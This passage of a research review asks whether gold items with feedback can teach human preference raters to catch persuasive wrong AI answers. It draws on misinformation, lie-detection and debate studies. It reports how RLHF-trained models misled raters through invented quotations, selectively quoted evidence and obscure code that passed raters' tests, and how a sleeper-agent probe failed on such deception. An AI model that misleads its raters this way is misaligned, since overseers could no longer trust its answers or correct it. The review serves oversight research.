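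The game's designers also found that results depended on which headlines players rated. In a survey of 968 players, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, also swapped two sets of headlines between groups. Ratings of false news fell by 0.20 standard deviations on one set and hardly at all on the other. An organiser who tests raters on one gold set before training and a different one afterwards could mistake a difference between the sets for an effect of training, unless half the raters get the sets in the opposite order.

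| Experiment | Test items | Time of test | Effect on telling true from false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basol and colleagues | Posts not in the game, but already rated once | Straight after | None detectable in the reanalysis |
| Graham and colleagues | Posts already rated once | Straight after | None |
| Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues | New headlines, with sources removed | Straight after | None |
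| Leder and colleagues, first experiment | Posts already rated once, but without feedback | One week later | Better average ratings of both kinds |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | New headlines | Straight after | None |

None of these experiments had anyone write new falsehoods to get past the people who had been trained. Several made the test easier by using false posts built on the same techniques that the game teaches. The results therefore show how well a lesson works against material that stays the same, but not how long it would work against someone who had studied the lesson.

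In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, participants who got a lesson about accuracy became slightly better, by 0.11 standard deviations, at spotting false statements that argued for delaying climate action, but no better at spotting false statements in favour of climate action. Raters who practise on wrong answers that overstate a medicine's benefits might similarly keep missing answers that overstate its dangers.

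The effects also fade. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, the extra suspicion was gone after nine weeks unless participants had been tested repeatedly in the meantime. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, the benefit of one brief session lasted seven days, but the benefit of a five-day game had disappeared by the follow-up. Neuroscience News reports a University of Oxford study in which resistance depended on how well people remembered the training, and reminders made the resistance last longer. Gold items spread through a queue could serve as reminders.

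### What lie-detection training achieves

People without training correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, slightly better than chance. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Trained people were more accurate by 0.33 standard deviations overall, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people.

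Hauch and colleagues could measure accuracy on lies and on truths separately in 11 of the studies. Training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by 0.06. If training had only made people more suspicious, they would have misjudged truthful statements more often, so they probably did learn something. But when trainers taught the signs of truthfulness instead of the signs of lying, only accuracy on truths improved.

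Training in verbal content cues, which concern what a person says, worked best. Feedback alone had only a small effect, as did training in body language or tone of voice. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues tested a popular form of body-language training that teaches people to recognise very brief facial expressions. They randomly assigned 90 people to that course, a bogus course or no course, then asked them to judge videos of people who were lying or telling the truth. The trained group was no better than the others at telling lies from truth.

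Preference raters see only text, so the advantage of verbal cues is encouraging. But an AI system can produce right and wrong answers in much the same way, so its answers may lack the signs that distinguish what a person remembers from what they made up.

This may also explain why practice with feedback succeeds with some materials and fails with others. People who practise on labelled examples get better at identifying butterflies, birds, X-rays and painters' styles, where examples of the same category share visible features. Seabrooke and colleagues report that such practice markedly improved people's ability to tell photographs of real faces from AI-generated ones. A false headline may look exactly like a true one, and readers can't learn what happened by studying more examples. Practice should therefore help raters spot persuasive wrong answers only if those answers share a detectable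 flaw or the practice teaches raters to check facts.

### Practice with AI advice

Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, gave some participants a short tutorial before they made decisions with a model's help. Some cases differed from the data used to build the model, and models tend to make more mistakes on such cases. After a suitable tutorial, participants who were good at the task themselves relied less on the model for those cases, but participants who were poor at it relied on the model as much as before.

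In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logical reasoning questions along with AI advice. Some of them took a tutorial that showed the advice could be wrong. People who had overestimated their own ability had been ignoring too much good advice, and the tutorial helped them use it better. The researchers also found signs that people who had underestimated themselves used the advice less well after the tutorial, so similar training could make some raters worse.

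Both experiments tested people in the same session as the tutorial, and neither adapted the wrong advice to people who had taken the tutorial. Both also predate the wide use of AI systems that argue fluently for their answers, and a wrong recommendation is easier to doubt when it comes without an argument.

If training changes only response bias, people will follow less wrong advice but may also make more mistakes overall. Suppose an AI system is right on 80% of two-choice questions, and a person follows 90% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. She answers 78% of the questions correctly. Training then lowers her general trust, so she follows 75% of the right advice and 47% of the wrong. Her d′ stays the same, but her accuracy falls to about 71%.

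### What added suspicion costs

Seabrooke and colleagues make the same point about news. Most people see far more true stories than false ones, so a lesson that lowers trust in both is likely to do more harm than good. One kind of error can also do more damage than the other. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting sound evidence for COVID-19 vaccines is worse than believing that phone masts cause the disease.

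How much suspicion harms preference data depends on what raters learn to distrust. If a rater trusts every answer a little less, she grades single answers lower, but her choices between two answers stay the same because she marks both down equally. Her choices get worse if she learns to distrust the qualities that made the wrong answers persuasive, such as careful reasoning and a confident tone, because good answers often have them too.

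The Bradley–Terry formula can show how this works. As in the earlier example, suppose the correct answer deserves a 2-point lead and tidy reasoning adds 3 points to any answer that has it. Suppose also that only the wrong answer has tidy reasoning in 5% of pairs, and only the right answer has it in 50%. The table gives the share of pairs in which the rater picks the right answer.

| Pairs | Tidy reasoning adds 3 points (before training) | Adds nothing | Costs 1 point |
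|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong answer has tidy reasoning (5%) | 27% | 88% | 95% |
| Only the right answer has it (50%) | 99% | 88% | 73% |
| Both have it, or neither does (45%) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| All pairs | 91% | 88% | 81% |

With these invented shares, suspicion nearly eliminates the errors on persuasive wrong answers but makes the data worse. In the last column, raters mark sound answers down for including reasoning. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to penalise reasoning, and the AI system would learn to leave it out, making its mistakes harder for users to find.

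A rater who learned to redo the sum would improve in the first row without getting worse in the second. If the better-argued answer is wrong in every gold pair, the organiser can't distinguish her from a rater who has merely become suspicious of good arguments, so the set also needs pairs in which the better-argued answer is right. The feedback should cover both kinds, since raters who hear only about the well-argued answers that fooled them have good reason to start marking such answers down.

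## Experiments in which raters judged persuasive wrong AI answers

People wrote the fake headlines and phishing emails in those experiments to mislead. An AI system can mislead raters without any such intention, simply through training on their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how large this effect can be. Raters judged answers a model gave before and after this training, and the researchers used independent labels to identify the wrong answers.

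### Before and after training for approval

The study used two tasks. For reading, the researchers took long passages and questions from QuALITY and kept two choices for each question, the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The model picked one and wrote an argument for it. For programming, the model wrote a program for each problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied, 34 on average.

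Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. They first learned to imitate good examples. The researchers then trained them to earn high scores from a stand-in for human approval, and tried three of these:

- For reading, a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question.
- Also for reading, a reward model that had learned from the choices of Chatbot Arena users.
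- For programs, a rule that gave a point if the program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule matched raters' verdicts almost as well as two raters matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

None of these scores rewarded deception as such. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether it would appear under ordinary training.

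The researchers hired 45 freelancers for the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. Everyone judged ten training items first. The researchers kept 35 of the readers, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They kept 10 of the programmers, dropping those who were very careless or who cheated, for example by handing in evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's work.

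In the main task, raters had three minutes to check an argument against the passage, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own tests. They reported 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% confidence that the answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. They didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and no rater saw the same question twice. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, pay ranged from $1 for a fully confident wrong verdict to $9 for a correct one.

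| Task and stand-in for approval | False positive rate, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. The model's own accuracy barely improved. In the top row, raters who had read the passage and the argument did worse than chance.

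Raters might simply have become readier to accept everything, but the published figures suggest otherwise. If the model's accuracy stays the same, each extra wrong answer that raters accept adds to both their approval rate and their error rate. Each extra right answer they accept adds to approval and reduces errors. Half the sum of the two changes is therefore the rise in accepted wrong answers, and half the difference is the rise in accepted right answers. Both are in percentage points of all answers:

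| Task and stand-in | Change in approval | Change in errors | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Programs | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 | about 0 |

The calculation is rough because the model's accuracy changed a little. But raters accepted many more wrong answers and hardly any more right ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart.

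Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in errors either. Raters used the full three minutes on reading questions for both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. Gold items that deter rushing would have had little effect here.

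The researchers also trained models on actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did for models trained on the stand-ins. This suggests that the gap between what raters approve and what is correct was the main cause.

### How the wrong answers got through

On reading questions, the trained model was better than the untrained one at inventing evidence. When asked what redirecting money to open-access journals could do, the untrained model argued loosely for the wrong choice, while the trained model made up quotations full of economic figures, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model was also better at picking out real sentences that seemed to support a wrong choice, which fooled even raters who checked the passage. Its arguments were more consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes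 switched from defending one choice to defending the other. The fallacies in its reasoning were also harder to see.

The programs got past raters' usual checks in three ways:

- Wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. In one pair, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's, yet the rater caught only the untrained model's program.
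- The code was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on following it and relied on their tests.
- It contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as code that would crash on an unusual input.

The raters' tests were new to the model. It had been rewarded only for passing two easy tests from the original set, but what it learned also helped it pass the kind of tests people tend to write.

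### A detector that worked only on planted deception

Wen and colleagues then tried a probe, a detector that reads the activity inside a model as it processes text. MacDiarmid and colleagues had developed it and tested it on a sleeper agent, a model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. They compared the model's activity when it answered "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference as a sign of bad behaviour. The probe separated the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its sound ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method with a small neural network and a search over its settings, but on their own model it did little better than guessing.

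The result suggests that raters who learn from gold items with planted errors, such as the bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted in code, may still miss the errors that training for approval produces. This is an inference, since Wen and colleagues didn't test raters on planted errors, and a probe uses a model's internal activity while a rater reads its text. The third way in which programs got past raters is a more direct reason for concern, because a gold set full of crashes on unusual inputs would reward raters for looking for the mistakes that the trained model had stopped making.

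### What the screening can't tell us

The ten training items worked like a small gold test, but raters who passed it still accepted most of the trained model's wrong arguments, so a screen of this kind isn't enough to prevent such errors. Whether the screen helped is unknown, because the researchers had no unscreened group for comparison. Ten items are also too few to separate good raters from average ones. The screen for programmers removed people who cheated or were careless, not those with the lowest scores.

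The study also had no group that got continuing feedback on wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether training could have lowered the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two tasks, didn't compare more and less capable raters, and asked only whether an answer was correct.

The pay scheme for programs makes the confidence reports hard to use. A rater who thinks her verdict is as likely to be right as wrong still earns the most on average by claiming 100% confidence ($5, compared with $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for saying she is unsure). A proper scoring rule would pay best on average for an honest report. Wen and colleagues knowingly used a different rule to discourage "unsure" reports, and they warn against reading the reports as probabilities. Many raters still didn't choose the best-paying report, since after training the increase in accepted wrong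 programs came mainly at 75% confidence.

### Judges who hear one side

Other experiments presented wrong answers through an advocate who had to defend them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave judges a hard question about a science fiction story they weren't allowed to read. A single advocate who had the story argued for either the right or the wrong answer, which the researchers assigned at random. The judge could ask questions over several rounds and see verified quotations. For comparison, other judges heard two advocates argue for opposite answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with AI advocates, and Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19.

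| Experiment | Advocates | Accuracy with one advocate | Accuracy with two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly trained debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, selected for persuasiveness | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |

Judges who guessed would have scored 50%. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human advocates of the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, apparently because it argued badly for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues studied what happens as this weakness of 2023 models disappears. They had the AI write up to 32 versions of each message and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Stricter selection made AI judges who heard one advocate less accurate, because it helped advocates of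 wrong answers more than advocates of right ones. This trend was measured with AI judges, although human judges also did much worse when the single advocate was wrong.

The COVID-19 experiment shows most clearly what an advocate does to people who start with an opinion. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Each judged a claim as true or false, discussed it with the AI over three rounds, and judged it again. Among mainstream judges with one advocate, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Among sceptics it rose from 59.3% to 64.3%, and for everyone together it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. Regrouping the published results by whether the advocate was right shows where the fall came from:

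| Judges | Advocate's position | Agreed with it before | Agreed with it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Right | 63% | 86% |
| Mainstream | Wrong | 36% | 71% |
| Sceptical | Right | 61% | 82% |
| Sceptical | Wrong | 42% | 53% |

Advocates for the correct answer moved the two groups by similar amounts, but advocates for the wrong answer moved mainstream judges by 35 points and sceptics by 11. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities are also quicker to trust an adviser that cites scientific papers. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance, though (p = 0.11). Judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Their Brier score after hearing one advocate was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

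A rater who grades a single answer is much like a judge who hears one advocate, except that the rater usually can't ask questions. Comparing two answers with different conclusions is closer to hearing two advocates, but the answers don't respond to each other, and they may contain the same mistake if one model wrote both.

### Whether judges improve with practice

Michael and colleagues gave their judges something close to gold items with feedback. After every session the judge saw the correct answer. A leaderboard ranked judges by their average score under a proper scoring rule:

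score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds she asked for. The group also met regularly to review sessions that had gone wrong. Judges learned to ask for longer quotations, to press the advocate for evidence against the other answer, and not to trust someone merely for being responsive.

Everyone went through all of this, so there is no untrained group, and the published results don't compare judges' early sessions with their later ones. The one-sided sessions also started only in June 2023, months after the debates, with a different mix of participants. The judges were still fairly easy to fool. With a single human advocate they averaged −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at once and stopping. They were overconfident whenever they claimed 90% or more.

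Advocates also received advice at the meetings. One suggestion was that an advocate of the wrong answer, when asked for contrary evidence, could say the text contained none. If the judges became more skilled, they may therefore have faced more skilled advocates, much as better raters might face a model that has trained on their judgments.

Khan and colleagues cut their judges from 30 to 21 based on how well the judges agreed with one another and how good their explanations were, not by checking their answers against known ones. After the initial training, the researchers gave no feedback, so that learning wouldn't affect the results. The judges worked through several batches over the following weeks, but each batch had different questions, and the models, instructions or length limits usually changed as well. Comparing early and late batches therefore can't isolate the effect of practice.

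### Persuasion by newer systems

The AI systems in these experiments are two or more generations old. The best evidence on current systems is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In 18,978 text conversations, human persuaders or AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tried to change people's minds about British policy questions or get them to donate to charity. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

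Opinions on policy have no correct answer, so the study doesn't measure how often people accept errors, but the researchers did check the factual claims made in the conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

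The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12, and its advantage over the debaters vanished. This suggests that organisers could test limiting the length of answers, or giving raters more time per claim, alongside any training. Nobody in the study was judging correctness, though, so these changes may not help raters who are.

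Hackenburg and colleagues also coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only 1.0 point more persuasive (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). Because the coaching was for persuaders, it doesn't show whether listeners can learn to resist persuasion. It does show that detailed feedback can change how people work without clearly changing the result. An organiser who sees raters checking more sources after feedback would still need to measure how many wrong answers they accept.

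### Gold items from a model's own persuasive errors

None of these five studies trained one group of raters on gold items, left another untrained, and tested both on new persuasive answers. But they suggest that better training items would include persuasive wrong answers. Ordinary gold sets contain few of these. The trained model in Wen and colleagues' study produced many, and raters accepted about two thirds of its wrong arguments.

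An organiser could collect them in four steps:

1. Have the latest model answer questions that a test suite, a calculation or a source text can settle.
2. Keep the wrong answers and show each to several raters who don't know the result.
3. Put the answers that many of them accepted into the gold set, along with equally well-argued right answers.
4. After a rater judges an item, show her the correct verdict and the exact step or quotation that was false.

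Items made this way contain errors that a model made unprompted and that real raters missed. The items are still limited to questions whose correct answer someone can establish.

The second step can make feedback look more effective than it is if progress is measured on the same items. Suppose half of the wrong answers fool 30% of raters and the other half fool 70%. The organiser shows each answer to five raters and keeps those that at least four accept. On average, 86% of the raters in this trial will have accepted the answers that are kept, partly by luck. About 68% of new raters will accept them, even without training. An organiser who used 86% as the starting point would wrongly credit the feedback with an 18-point improvement.

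One small result also suggests that the hardest examples may not be the best for training. Khan and colleagues gave AI judges a few solved examples before each decision. Two to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points. Using only examples that human judges had got wrong worked no better, and with more than four of these, accuracy started to fall. People may learn differently, especially if they also get an explanation, but a mixture of easy and hard items seems a safer first choice.

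### When the next model adapts

Even after raters learn to catch the current model's errors, their false positive rate can rise again, because the next model trains on their new judgments, which still give high scores to the errors they miss. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers rely on invented quotations and half on subtle fallacies, and raters accept 65% of both. Training raters on gold items cuts their acceptance of invented quotations to 20%, so the false positive rate falls to 42.5%. The next model then makes far fewer invented quotations, which are now 10% of its wrong answers. The false positive rate rises to 60.5%, even though raters catch each type of error as often as before.

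This could still be progress. If the model stopped inventing quotations because it now answers more questions correctly, raters have fewer wrong answers to accept. If it merely replaced the quotations with fallacies, the raters' new skill has helped very little. The false positive rate can't distinguish these outcomes because it covers only wrong answers, so an organiser should also track accepted wrong answers as a share of all answers. If 40% of answers are wrong and raters accept 65% of those, that share is 26%. If the next model gets only 30% wrong and raters still accept 65% of those, the share falls to 19.5%.

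How quickly a model adapts will depend on how much its training rewards passing raters' checks. Two easy tests were enough for the programming model to get past tests it had never seen. Frequent updates to the gold set should help, but an updated set always comes from an existing model, while the raters' judgments train the next one.

### A trial that would measure transfer

A trial would have to test raters on answers from a later model than the one that supplied the gold items. Raters could work for, say, four weeks in one of four groups, with random assignment:

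| Group | What is in the queue | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No gold | Ordinary items only | |
| Hidden gold | The same, plus ordinary gold items; raters know that checks exist but get no results | Extra care from knowing about the checks |
| Gold with feedback | The same gold items, with the correct answer and the reason after each | Learning from feedback |
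| Persuasive gold with feedback | The same number of gold items, made from errors that fooled raters and from well-argued right answers | The kind of item |

Raters in every group should do the same amount of work for the same average pay. The organiser shouldn't dismiss anyone during the trial, and should count anyone who leaves as part of their original group. A short test without feedback before the four weeks begin would show whether the groups started out alike.

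Feedback then stops, and everyone judges answers from the later model, which are mixed into the queue without notice. Half of these answers are right. The wrong ones should be a random sample of the model's wrong answers, because picking the most persuasive would let luck distort the result again, as it did with the 86% figure. Some should contain kinds of error that appear in neither gold set, to test far transfer. A second test a month later would show whether any gain lasts.

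The number of judgments each group needs depends on the smallest change worth detecting. For two false positive rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula with 5% significance and 80% power is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Wen and colleagues found a false positive rate of about 65% for a trained model. To detect a fall from 65% to 55%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.475 / 0.01, or about 373 judgments of wrong answers per group. This assumes independent judgments, which would require 373 raters giving one each. Judgments by the same rater are correlated because some people are easier to fool. If each rater gives m judgments and the correlation within a rater is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 727 judgments, or 37 raters.

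Nobody knows the real correlation in advance, and it matters more than the number of items per rater:

| Wrong answers judged by each rater | Raters per group if ρ = 0.05 | Raters per group if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 105 |
| 20 | 37 | 90 |
| 40 | 28 | 83 |

If raters differ a lot, giving each one more items hardly helps, and the organiser has to find more people. Making three planned comparisons at a combined 5% significance level would also raise the 37 to about 49. Every group should judge the same wrong answers, and there should be dozens of them, since a result from five answers might reflect only those five.

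The final test has four groups of 37 raters, and each rater judges 20 right and 20 wrong answers, for a total of 5,920 judgments. At three minutes each, that is about 300 hours, twice the 150 hours of human work in Wen and colleagues' study. The four weeks of rating cost much more, but a company could use rating work it already pays for.

A stricter version would train a small model on each group's judgments and have the raters in that group judge its answers. This would show whether gold training still helps raters after a model has adapted to their judgments, which can't be tested with a later model trained on other people's judgments. It looks feasible for models as small as those Wen and colleagues used. They trained their reward model for similar reading arguments on 8,525 judgments, which is about 230 for each rater in a group of 37, or 11.5 hours of work each at three minutes per judgment.

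The test includes right answers to show whether feedback makes raters better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more suspicious. Suppose feedback lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 65% to 55%. If raters still accept 85% of right answers, d′ rises from 0.65 to 0.91, but if they now accept only 78%, d′ stays at 0.65. A trial of this size could easily miss that 7-point difference. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 480 independent judgments of right answers per group. With 20 judgments per rater and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, that becomes about 940 judgments, or 47 raters per group instead of 37.
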